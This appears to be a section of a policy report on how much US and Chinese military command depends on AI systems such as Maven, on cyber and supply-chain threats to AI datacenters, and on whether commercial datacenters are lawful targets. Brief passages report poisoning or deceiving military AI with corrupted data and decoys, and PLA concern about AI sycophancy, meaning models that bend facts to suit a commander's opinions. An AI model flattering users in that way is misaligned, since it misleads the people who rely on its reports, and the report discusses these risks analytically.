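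Some protections would also make a copy of the weights easier to lose. Gekker and colleagues propose a sealed hardware module that holds the weights, runs the model and erases its secrets if someone tampers with it. An attacker who couldn't steal that copy might still be able to trigger the erasure. The module is probably several years from production.

An owner also can't count on moving the weights once a war looks likely. RAND suggests limiting all outbound network traffic from protected sites to around 5% of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, sending out the whole file would take about twenty years, for the owner as well as for a thief. The owner therefore needs a backup in place beforehand, or someone has to carry a copy out by hand.

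## Command systems that depend on AI

Command is the part of an operational system that the PLA most wants to disable. According to a July 2026 article in *PLA Daily*, command and control has always been the key part of that system and influenced who wins. The United States now uses AI for much of this work, and China is trying to do the same. A command system is any military system used to gather information, choose targets or give orders. It depends on AI if it works markedly worse when its AI is unavailable or wrong.

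### What American and allied forces use

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes it as a single map on which staff can see intelligence from many sources, pick a target and order a strike. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video with AI. Every combatant command, the top level of American headquarters, was using it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered officials to make it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

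The war against Iran sped up Maven's spread. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. He also told Congress that the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Both officials were asking Congress for more money for AI, so they had a reason to stress its successes.

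On unclassified networks, staff use language models through a portal called GenAI.mil, which had more than 1.2 million users by May 2026. The portal first offered Google's Gemini, then added ChatGPT and Grok in August, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Stanley's examples of its use are mostly office work, such as looking up legal requirements. On classified networks, commanders can use language models inside Maven to request lists of targets of a given type, such as radar stations, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

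Anthropic's Claude was the only language model in Maven until 2026. Anthropic then refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In late February the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its models within six months. In March the military was still using Claude against Iran because it had become too important to remove, according to a Washington Post report cited by The Decoder.

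The military depended heavily on having a language model but much less on having Anthropic's in particular. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by 10 September about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models, and that Maven had moved "months ago". Maven users now have ChatGPT and Grok. Vincent (2026) also reports, in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, that in November the Pentagon renamed Stanley's office, which oversees Maven, as the Super Intelligence Office.

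NATO allies also use Maven. According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, AI is integral to targeting in the American, Chinese, Russian, Ukrainian and British militaries, and only the scale and pace of the strikes on Iran were new. In *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* (2026), Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu of the PLA's National Defense University describe a Ukrainian tool, Marichka, that drafts several plans of action for brigades and regiments, and a nine-month NATO trial of software from the American company Anduril for sharing information about the air war. Japan has hired Fujitsu to develop an "AI staff officer" by 2028, but the budget of about 100 million yen, well under a million dollars, suggests an early experiment.

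### From a sensor to an order

Suppose a drone over a desert films a truck that may be carrying missiles. The video travels by radio or satellite to a classified network's datacenter, which may be far away. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said Amazon keeps classified and sensitive government work in the United States, according to DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*.

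In the datacenter, Maven's software converts the video into a common format and places it on the map with the other data. The command for the Middle East fed 179 data sources into Maven in 2024 and has added more since. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting the data.

A computer vision model, which recognises objects in images, then draws a yellow box around the truck and labels it as a possible launcher. An analyst confirms or rejects the label, and can ask a language model whether similar trucks have appeared nearby, what the enemy might be doing and how to respond. Another algorithm uses distance, fuel and time to strike to rank the aircraft and missiles that could hit the truck. A commander approves one, the order goes out through the same system, and the drone's next pictures show whether the strike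 worked.

| Stage | What could go wrong | Effect on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Camouflage, decoys or jamming | False or missing information enters the flow |
| Link to the datacenter | Congestion or a break | Information arrives late or stops |
| Datacenter and shared map | An outage, or altered data | Information stops for everyone, or everyone sees the same error |
| Vision model and analyst | Missed targets, or more alerts than people can check | Tempo drops |
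| Language model | Unavailable, or plausible but wrong | Tempo drops, or the commander chooses badly |
| Ranking and approval | Old data on friendly forces, or a commander who distrusts the result | Tempo drops |

In *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, a *PLA Daily* article on China Military Online, Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin list Maven's weaknesses. They write that tests and use have shown its recognition to be much less accurate under strong jamming, among city buildings and against deception, but they do not cite the tests. They add that secret data is stored centrally, that the volume of output can overload commanders, and that allies' data laws make intelligence sharing fragile. Only the point about central storage concerns the datacenter, so an attacker who followed their list would mostly try to deceive the sensors and overwhelm the staff.

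A delay can do as much harm as a complete break. Suppose a mobile launcher will drive away in 30 minutes, and the kill chain takes 12 minutes with AI and 45 without. Losing the AI slows the chain by less than a factor of four, but the launcher escapes. The same delay would do almost no harm if the target were a bridge. A force that mostly hunts mobile launchers therefore depends on AI far more than one that bombs fixed sites.

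### A test of dependence

To test dependence, take the AI away, see what the unit can still do and how fast, and compare that with what the operation requires. A unit that still does enough was using AI for convenience. The share of necessary work that it loses is

loss = max(0, 1 − m/q)

where

- m is the amount of work per day that the unit can do without the AI, using its staff and any backup
- q is the amount of work per day that the operation requires

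Output without AI should be compared with q, the number of targets a force needs each day, because a unit may produce far more with AI than anyone needs. The 13,000 strikes in 38 days averaged about 340 a day. CSIS describes the more than 1,000 targets that American forces struck in the war's first 24 hours as ten times what was possible before Maven. If that means staff could handle only about 100 targets a day by hand, a campaign that needed 340 a day would lose about 70% of its targeting without AI, while a force with missiles and aircraft for only 30 strikes a day would lose none.

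The tenfold figure can't be a limit on what a large military could do without this software. In 2003 American-led forces hit roughly 20,000 aimpoints in Iraq in about a month, which is a comparable campaign even though one target may contain several aimpoints. The software makes a bigger difference to staffing. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000 people.

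This ratio gives a rough estimate of how much output a cell loses when the software fails. If output by hand is proportional to staff, a cell of 20 would keep about 1% of its output, and adding 180 trained reserves would raise that to 10%. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the cell would work on the most important targets first and keep some of its computers and communications.

Losing only the language model would do much less harm. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it five times faster again. If so, a cell that lost its language model would still work ten times as fast as one working by hand. This matters for frontier AI infrastructure because the language model needs a large server, while a computer vision model can run on a small one. The language model, which comes from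 a frontier AI company, may be the part of Maven that commanders could most easily do without.

Office work shows that a slowdown alone does not amount to dependence. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, which lack some of its features. The official's office still functions. If GenAI.mil went down, many people's work would be slower and more frustrating, but few operations would stop.

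The required amount q can also rise during a war. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on software that would speed up planning further. If an enemy used similar software, methods that were fast enough in 2003 might be too slow to catch its launchers or protect friendly ones.

Meanwhile, m may be falling. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*), and it is spreading into logistics. The US command in Europe is using a version of it to replace its older shared battlefield picture. If the military shuts down the old systems, staff will have nothing to go back to. The Army is writing a standard eight-hour course for Maven operators (U.S. Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*).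 Eight hours may be enough to learn the software, but learning to build a target list without it takes much longer.

### Evidence from failures and exercises

None of these figures directly measures how well staff work after losing their AI. They come from comparing staff who have AI with earlier staff who didn't, or from officials' estimates. The military could measure the effect directly by switching off the AI halfway through an exercise and timing the same people before and after. It would have good reason to keep the results secret, since an enemy could use them to estimate how much an attack would achieve.

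The US Air Force recently ran its fifth experiment on human and machine decisions at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Li and Ji report that it tested how well AI handles large amounts of battlefield data and proposes actions against strong opposition. The experiment is useful, but it provides little evidence of how staff would cope if they lost the AI. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues that militaries should judge AI by how well people and machines adapt together, as well as by how reliable the model is. An exercise with the AI switched off would test that ability to adapt.

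Li and Ji also cite reports that in NATO's 2025 Hedgehog exercise, a team of ten Ukrainians using the Delta battlefield software defeated two NATO battalions in simulated fighting. The Ukrainians also had drones and years of combat experience, so the result doesn't measure how much a force suffers without such software.

A real outage offers a better hint of how a sudden loss of information affects a battle. On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, reported that it was down along the entire front and that some missions went ahead without live video. No Russian breakthrough followed, but the outage was short and Russia had no warning of it. An attacker who caused one deliberately could have troops ready to take advantage.

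The replacement of Claude is the best public evidence on how long it takes to change models. Maven had moved to another model at most about six months after the Pentagon's decision, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, said that getting a model onto classified networks takes a lot of work. But Claude kept running during the change, so nobody had to fight without a language model. Before 2026, the Pentagon had no second model ready, and a sudden loss might have left Maven without one for weeks or months. The Pentagon now has at least two models, so the same failure might last only as long as it takes to switch.

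### Why paralysis is unlikely

The military's use of and plans for local computing are the strongest reason to expect that an attack on a distant datacenter would not paralyse American command. The Pentagon has already installed small Maven computers with forward units in the Middle East. It also wants to build an "AI Arsenal" with three levels: national centres of over 100 MW for training models on secret data, regional centres of over 10 MW, and movable systems of up to 1 MW that can work without an outside connection.

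Even the smallest level, at one megawatt, can support around 700 H100 chips, enough to hold more than two dozen copies of a frontier model. A disconnected headquarters would probably have enough computing power, but its map would go out of date because its local model would not receive what satellites or other units' drones had found since the link failed.

Most of this is still a plan, and in September Congress was still considering the funding. Mazol called secure computing one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges and said the department can't train models on classified data in commercial datacenters. If Congress funds only the large national centers, the military could end up with a few sites whose loss would hurt it more than losing any commercial campus would now.

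Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake, mainly because a supplier might fall behind its competitors. Having both ChatGPT and Grok protects Maven's users if one company refuses a task, goes out of business or releases a bad model, but not if Palantir's platform fails, since users reach both models through it, or if both models run in the same datacenter and it fails. Critics have raised the problem of dependence on a single contractor, according to Military.com's *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026).

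The oldest backup is staff trained to do the work by hand. The US Naval Academy dropped most of its teaching of navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015 out of concern that an enemy could disrupt GPS. Targeting by hand takes far more people than navigating by the stars, so preserving that skill would be expensive. The Pentagon would have to keep hundreds of trained people for a job that 20 can do when the AI is working.

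Together these backups make it unlikely that losing AI would stop American command for a whole war. They do much less to prevent a slowdown of hours or a few days while staff find out what has failed, reconnect to other machines and stop trusting old data. An attacker who planned around that slowdown could gain a lot without paralysing command, especially against mobile targets.

### The PLA's own systems and doubts

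Much less is known about AI in Chinese headquarters. Chang's *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, published in the Taiwanese navy's journal, names two AI decision systems, Zhanlu ("war skull") and Xianzhi ("prophet"). Chang says they shorten the PLA's decision cycle and fill in missing parts of the battlefield picture, which would make it harder for Taiwan to hide its forces. This is an opponent's assessment of systems tied to wargames, so it is weak evidence that Chinese commanders would rely on them in a war. If the PLA wanted language models, it could run Chinese open-weight ones on its own servers, where no company could withdraw them.

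PLA writers want AI mainly for speed. An article in PLA Daily (2021) claims that the cycle of observing, deciding and acting took about three days in the Gulf War, three hours over Kosovo, 19 minutes in Afghanistan and 10 minutes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It concludes that a commander who relies on experience alone is now too slow. These figures probably compare different kinds of strike. The cycle also shortened to 10 minutes before modern AI existed, which suggests that better sensors, communications and staff work can provide much of the speed.

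If the PLA gains this speed, it will also have the same weakness. Chang recommends that Taiwan corrupt the data that Chinese AI relies on and use decoys to mislead it. Chang also recommends that Taiwan's own forces use AI tools within "mission command", in which officers understand the purpose of an operation well enough to continue when they stop receiving orders.

The PLA may prepare for lost communications in a different way. Dahm (2020), a retired US Navy intelligence officer, argues in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* that the PLA believes it can build command into its plans and systems before a war starts. He thinks Westerners are wrong to expect Chinese forces to be helpless once an enemy cuts them off from headquarters. If AI helped write the plan months earlier, losing a datacenter on the first day would matter less. The troops would still have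 trouble if the enemy did something the planners hadn't foreseen, which is when they would most need new orders.

Some Chinese scholars think that AI makes forces harder to paralyse. *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, 2020) argues that AI encourages decentralised networks that change shape during a battle and survive damage better. This fits drones that choose their own route and work together without a headquarters better than it fits Maven, because Maven gathers everything onto one map. Li and Ji also expect future command systems to spread across many sites and repair themselves. They cite Arcadia, a French system meant to keep its remaining data when an enemy destroys one node.

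Other Chinese writers worry more about AI being wrong than about losing it. An article in PLA Daily (2020) warned that algorithms are fragile when an enemy feeds them poisoned data, and that human supervision might weaken or disappear. In June 2026 the newspaper called AI that changes the facts to suit its user's opinions a "severe threat" (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). That September, Xie Siqiang of the Academy of Military Sciences warned in the newspaper that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgements. A November article argued that AI has not removed uncertainty from command but hidden it in every link of the chain.

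AI that flatters its user could be especially harmful in the PLA. PLA leaders micromanage and decide by consensus, so few junior officers would probably tell a general that the computer was only agreeing with him or her. The usual remedy in these articles is to leave the final decision to humans. Li and Ji also propose human checks and clear records of responsibility, because algorithms spread mistakes as fast as they produce correct answers. However, each check takes time, which removes some of the speed that made AI attractive.

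These opinion pieces can't show what the PLA's cyber units plan to do, but officers who see hidden error as the main danger in their own AI are likely to look for it in an opponent's AI. Zhang and Li's list of Maven's weaknesses, which begins with deception, fits that expectation. Deceiving Maven's sensors would not require attacking a datacenter.

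## Cyber access and supply chains as ways to disable AI infrastructure

Drones and missiles did most of the damage to datacenters in 2026, but few could reach a campus in Ohio or Indiana. An attacker could instead break into the networks of the datacenter or one of its utilities, or withhold parts needed for repairs. How quickly the owner recovers depends mostly on whether the attack damages software, which staff can reload, or equipment, which they have to replace.

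### Volt Typhoon

Prepositioning means gaining hidden access to an opponent's networks in peacetime to disrupt them in a crisis or war. The best-documented case is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Microsoft described the group in May 2023 and concluded with medium confidence that it was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia.

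American agencies were more certain by February 2024, when CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* concluded with high confidence that the group wanted to be able to move from office networks to the control systems that run physical equipment. The group had kept access to some victims for at least five years. It mostly collected passwords, studied the networks and waited, which is unusual for espionage. Some of its access would have let it interfere with cooling in server rooms, but the agencies confirmed only one case in which it had moved into a control system, from which it could have reached a second.

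Nobody knows how many organisations the group has entered. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report on AI infrastructure by the American Security Project, a research organisation, gives an FBI figure of about 200 victims, including thirteen gas pipeline operators. American agencies also confirmed thirteen operators as victims of a different Chinese campaign between 2011 and 2013, so the report may have merged the two. Rob Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, thinks investigators will never find some of the intrusions, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*.

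The FBI disrupted a network of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon used in early 2024, but the group continued operating. Researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecommunications company Lumen, found that it had switched to short-lived chains of hijacked devices and could build a new chain in under two minutes, according to Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*. The researchers have notified hundreds of victims over three years. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources who say the victims also include Energy Department facilities.

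Newer evidence makes the group's purpose less clear than it looked in 2024. The agencies had seen little data theft at that point, but Mike Horka, the lead researcher at Black Lotus Labs, has since seen the hackers take documents on military operations. Horka says in *Silent Train* (Zetter 2026) that the group was probably both spying and prepositioning. The best remaining evidence for prepositioning is the choice of victims. A small water utility holds little information worth years of spying, and the intrusions cluster in Hawaii, California and Texas, which have bases and suppliers that American forces would need in a Pacific war.

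Hackers who target infrastructure may be spying rather than preparing to disable it. QTFY, another group linked to the Chinese state, targeted power companies, telecommunications providers and hospitals for nearly a decade, according to MeriTalk. But an expert quoted in Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign* thought the campaign's length and the theft of data suggested "classic espionage".

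No public evidence shows that Volt Typhoon sought out AI datacenters. Texas has several of the largest campuses, but its military bases explain the group's interest in the state equally well. The most relevant victims may be companies that run computer systems for other organisations. According to Black Lotus Labs' *Silent Train* (2026), the group repeatedly attacked central management software, which controls many devices at once. An intruder in such software at a cloud provider might be able to disrupt several sites together, using up the spare capacity that would cover the loss of one.

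### From access to an outage

To stop a datacenter, a hacker who has broken into a utility must still reach the control systems, cause an outage and keep it going for longer than the datacenter's batteries and generators last. Large datacenters often store a day or two of generator fuel, which trucks can top up. Some AI campuses, however, don't have enough generators for all their chips.

A long intrusion does not always give hackers control of a utility's equipment. Volt Typhoon had access to the Littleton electric and water utility in Massachusetts for about 300 days and stole information about its control systems, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*. But MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack* credits the separation between the utility's networks with keeping the hackers out of the control network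 itself. Both accounts can be true, because utilities often keep diagrams and manuals on office computers.

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, hackers used their access to carry out destructive attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson.

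At the farms, the hackers damaged controllers that grid operators use to supervise the sites remotely. The operators lost contact, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska calculated that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. At the heating plant, it found signs of intruders from March 2025, nine months before the attack, though it could not confirm that the same group was responsible throughout. When the hackers tried to wipe the plant's computers, security software blocked them.

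Other cyberattacks have caused outages, but the victims usually recovered within days. In December 2023 Russian hackers wiped thousands of virtual servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, after at least seven months inside its network. About 24 million customers lost service, and Kyivstar needed roughly eight days to restore it fully. *Changing China’s Cyber Calculus* (Ferren, 2026) says that at least twelve American states reported attacks on water utilities in July 2026, and that some of the utilities lost pressure. Ferren attributes the wider campaign to Iran-backed hackers and cites a report in *The Telegraph* that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days that summer.

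The criticality measure used earlier shows how much these short outages matter. If a cyberattack stops two inference sites for five days, each site carries 30% of the load, and the remaining sites can absorb 20%, the loss is 0.4 × 5/30, or about 6.7%, over a 30-day war and 0.3% over a 720-day war. In the earlier example, where just one of the sites was lost for 180 days, the losses were 10% and 2.5% over the same war lengths. If the hidden access had only a 50% chance of working, the expected loss from the cyberattack would halve, though good timing could still make the attack worthwhile.

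The effects of a cyberattack can last much longer if it breaks machinery. The Stuxnet program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran had to replace them rather than reload software. For an AI datacenter, the equivalent would be damage to power or cooling equipment that takes months to replace.

### Gladstone AI's warning

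In April 2025, Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI security, published *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). The report draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists and on visits to datacenters with former special forces soldiers. It concludes that American datacenters rely on Chinese parts that China could tamper with or withhold, and that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company.

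Harris and Harris describe an attack that would cost as little as $20,000 and could disable a $2 billion datacenter for six months to a year, according to Perrigo in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. They redacted the details. They also learned of a real attack on a component of a large datacenter, which would have stopped the whole site for months if it had succeeded, but they did not name the site, the attacker or the component. Withholding such details is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the $20,000 covers the whole operation or only the equipment.

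The claim is plausible if one hard-to-replace part can stop the whole site and the owner has no spare. With a spare in a nearby warehouse, the same attack might stop the site for days instead of months. The figure therefore depends more on the owner's stock of spare parts than on the building's security.

The evidence of penetration is weaker. Harris and Harris's public examples include a Chinese group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, but OpenAI reported that it had blocked them. They also write that Chinese hackers who stole a Microsoft key gained full access to encrypted data on cloud servers. That 2023 breach was serious, but the hackers used the key to read email at about 22 organisations, including US government departments, and did not gain access to everything in Microsoft's cloud. In another breach that year, a hacker read discussions on an internal OpenAI forum, and OpenAI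 believed the person had no ties to a foreign government. All of these cases concern spying, and none shows hackers positioning themselves to shut down a datacenter.

OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims about its security "appear outdated". Greg Allen, an AI expert at CSIS, agreed that Chinese hackers have an advantage over the defences of American AI companies, but he was discussing the theft of intellectual property. The White House did not respond to Perrigo, although Harris and Harris said the full report had circulated there. The OECD's database of AI incidents has an entry titled *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025), but it does not corroborate the findings, because an AI system wrote its summary and the OECD does not present the database as its official view.

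### Parts that take years to replace

Replacement parts are scarce mainly because so many datacenters are being built at once. Companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on datacenters worldwide in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The American Security Project reports that about 60% of the datacenter capacity planned in the United States for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, and considers power the tightest constraint.

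The lead times in the table are approximate, and those for plants and refineries are the time needed to build new capacity.

| Input | Who supplies it | Lead time | American reliance on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Almost entirely TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Three years or more for a new plant | Low, but the main plants are within range of Chinese missiles |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Two to three years for a new plant | Low |
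| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC in Taiwan | About two years for a new plant | Low |
| Large transformers | Makers in several countries; the US imports about 80% | More than two years for an order in 2025 | Fairly low |
| Circuit boards, optical links and batteries | Chinese companies have large shares | Weeks to months in normal times | High |
| Liquid cooling parts | American, Taiwanese and, more recently, Chinese companies | Months | Growing |
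| Gallium and refined rare earths | China: about 99% of raw gallium and 90% of rare earth refining | Several years for a new refinery | Very high |
| Undersea cables | About 600 cables worldwide and a small fleet of repair ships | Days to weeks for a repair in peacetime | Some, for repairs in Asia |

TSMC's plants in Taiwan are more important to the future of AI than any datacenter. But destroying them wouldn't disable chips that are already running, so the loss would build up slowly. If the American stock of AI chips would otherwise double every year, a halt in deliveries would leave it about 5.5% smaller than planned after 30 days and 50% smaller after a year. Losing Colossus 2 would immediately remove perhaps 12% of the United States' AI computing power, a loss that the halt would take about ten weeks to match.

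China could halt Taiwan's chip production with a blockade, without attacking the plants, because Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel and chipmaking needs constant deliveries of chemicals and foreign spare parts. The disruption would therefore be a by-product of a war over Taiwan. China would suffer too, because its own industry buys Taiwanese chips.

TSMC's Arizona plants only partly reduce the danger that a Taiwan war poses to chip supply. The first plant took from 2021 to late 2024 to begin volume production. When it produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. Memory is less exposed to a Taiwan war because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of theirs in South Korea, but SK Hynix had already sold all its 2026 output by that October, so other makers could not easily have replaced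 its supply.

A datacenter can stop as soon as it loses a power transformer. A site with no spare and no second grid connection could wait years for an identical replacement, though its owner might borrow a unit from a utility or another campus. The United States buys most of its large transformers from South Korea, Mexico, Canada and Europe, so China has limited power to lengthen the wait. Each transformer is a trivial share of the national supply, and an attacker would have to damage them at many sites to change the course of a war.

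Chinese suppliers are strongest in the less prominent datacenter parts. The American Security Project lists circuit boards, the optical devices that connect servers, and cooling equipment among the parts American companies buy from China. Harris and Harris worry that such parts could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage. They give no public example of one in an AI datacenter, and Chinese manufacturers would lose a great deal of business if one were discovered. Withholding the parts is a simpler threat, because China would only have to stop shipping them.

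### Export controls as pressure

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use gallium in power electronics and optical links, and germanium in optical fibre. Some of the minerals, especially antimony, still reached American buyers through other countries, so the ban raised prices but did not stop industry. China suspended the ban for a year in November 2025.

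The rare earth controls worked faster. In April 2025 China began requiring licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, and within two months some American, European and Japanese carmakers had paused production. That October China announced wider rules, with case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. It suspended these too, for a year from November 2025, as part of a trade truce with the United States. China had still shown it was willing to name advanced chips and military AI as targets of its controls.

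Losing cheap parts can be as disruptive as losing rare ones. Also in October 2025, China blocked exports from the Chinese factory of Nexperia, a Dutch-based maker of simple chips that cost cents each. Honda began cutting production in North America before the end of the month. Car factories hold small stocks and need new parts every day, while a finished datacenter needs only replacements. A similar embargo would therefore slow construction of AI datacenters long before it stopped a running one.

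Harris and Harris predicted that deliveries of Chinese generators, transformers and other components would "lengthen mysteriously" as China quietly kept the equipment for itself. Longer waits alone can't confirm this, because the building boom would cause them anyway. A better sign would be Chinese suppliers delivering on time to other customers while American orders ran late.

Export controls are too slow to paralyse forces and are closer to the peacetime economic pressure of dissipative warfare. Their main use in a war might be to delay repairs. An attacker that had broken power or cooling equipment by other means could refuse to sell replacements.

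### Undersea cables

Undersea cables are the exception in the table because losing them could affect forces within minutes. They are more critical than any single datacenter for a Pacific headquarters that uses a model in the United States and has too little satellite capacity to replace the cables. Cable damage is routine, and owners repair 150 to 200 faults a year. In September 2025, cuts in the Red Sea slowed Microsoft's cloud services, but the company kept them running by rerouting traffic.

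Small islands have fewer cable routes. Taiwan's Matsu Islands lost both undersea cables in February 2023 and waited about 50 days for a full repair, relying on a weak radio link in the meantime. Repairs could take far longer in a war, because an unarmed ship would have to stay in one place for days within range of enemy missiles. A Chinese state-controlled company also operates some of the repair ships that serve East Asia. Cables carry so much other traffic that an attack on them would not be evidence that the attacker was targeting AI.

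### Cyberattacks and physical attacks compared

Distance protects a datacenter campus in Indiana from most Chinese missiles but not from Chinese hackers, who can also attack many places at once without using up weapons.

Hidden access is less reliable than a missile, because a routine update or password change may close it even if the defender never noticed the intrusion. The attacker also can't fully rehearse the attack on the real network without risking discovery. In Poland the damage varied between sites, partly because some machines had different passwords. Commanders who needed a datacenter to fail at a particular hour would want several separate ways in, or a missile as well.

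Most cyberattacks are easier to reverse than physical damage. *Taking a Bigger Byte* (Lin, 2026) quotes the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which predicted that US intervention in a Taiwan conflict would probably bring "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transport. Lin, who heads the cyber company Twenty Technologies, told a congressional commission that China most likely wants "selective paralysis", enough disruption to slow American forces and make intervention less attractive. The company has a commercial interest in the threat, but both judgements fit the record of outages lasting days. An attacker hoping to limit the war might prefer such an outage to killing people at a datacenter, but it could not be sure of keeping the war limited, because failures can spread from a utility to hospitals and homes.

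Deniability also favours cyberattacks over missiles, at least in peacetime, because radar and satellites would show at once where a missile had come from. CISA and its partners warned in April 2026 that networks of hijacked devices give Chinese hackers a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable way" to operate, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). Investigators often identify the country anyway, even when they disagree about the agency. After the Polish attacks, the security company ESET linked the destructive software to Russian military intelligence, while CERT Polska saw more overlap with a group tied to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB. During a war over Taiwan, most American officials would suspect China of causing a power failure even without a technical report.

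Cyber access is a poor deterrent because a state has to reveal it to threaten an opponent, who can then close it off. China may have found a way around this after others exposed the Volt Typhoon intrusions. At a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. The remarks were ambiguous, but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission, and officials concluded that China wanted to scare the United States away from a conflict over Taiwan, SecurityWeek reports. China still publicly denies involvement.

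## Whether a commercial AI datacenter is a lawful target

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits what states may attack in a war, regardless of who started it. It divides all objects into civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. A commercial datacenter is civilian by default, but it can lose that protection if armed forces use it or are about to.

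A target can be lawful without being a critical node. Destroying a building that runs one headquarters' spare software could be lawful but achieve almost nothing. But a datacenter that an enemy's forces badly need would usually be a military objective.

### The two-part test

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective. An object qualifies only if

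1. its nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action", and
2. destroying, capturing or disabling it "offers a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

China, Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but the definition is also customary law, which binds every state.

Unlike a warship, a commercial datacenter is not military by nature, so its status usually depends on its use, meaning what it does now, or its purpose, meaning what the enemy intends to do with it. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt write in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that the threshold for an effective contribution to military action is fairly low. Storing military intelligence, supporting operational planning or running military AI would meet it. Storing personnel files for the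 civilian rangers who look after US Army Corps of Engineers parks would not.

The second part is harder to meet because the advantage must be both concrete and military. According to Just Security's July 2026 primer *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, the general aim of pressing an enemy to give up does not count. Punishment, the most likely motive for Iran's March strikes on Amazon, therefore cannot make a datacenter a lawful target.

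Lawyers disagree about whether having backups legally protects a datacenter from attack. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one of several copies of military data still gives a definite advantage, though a small one. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, holds that an attacker should assess the advantage without considering backups. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that even a very valuable computer may not qualify as a lawful target if the military has several alternatives, so a datacenter's spare capacity can make attacking it unlawful as well as less useful.

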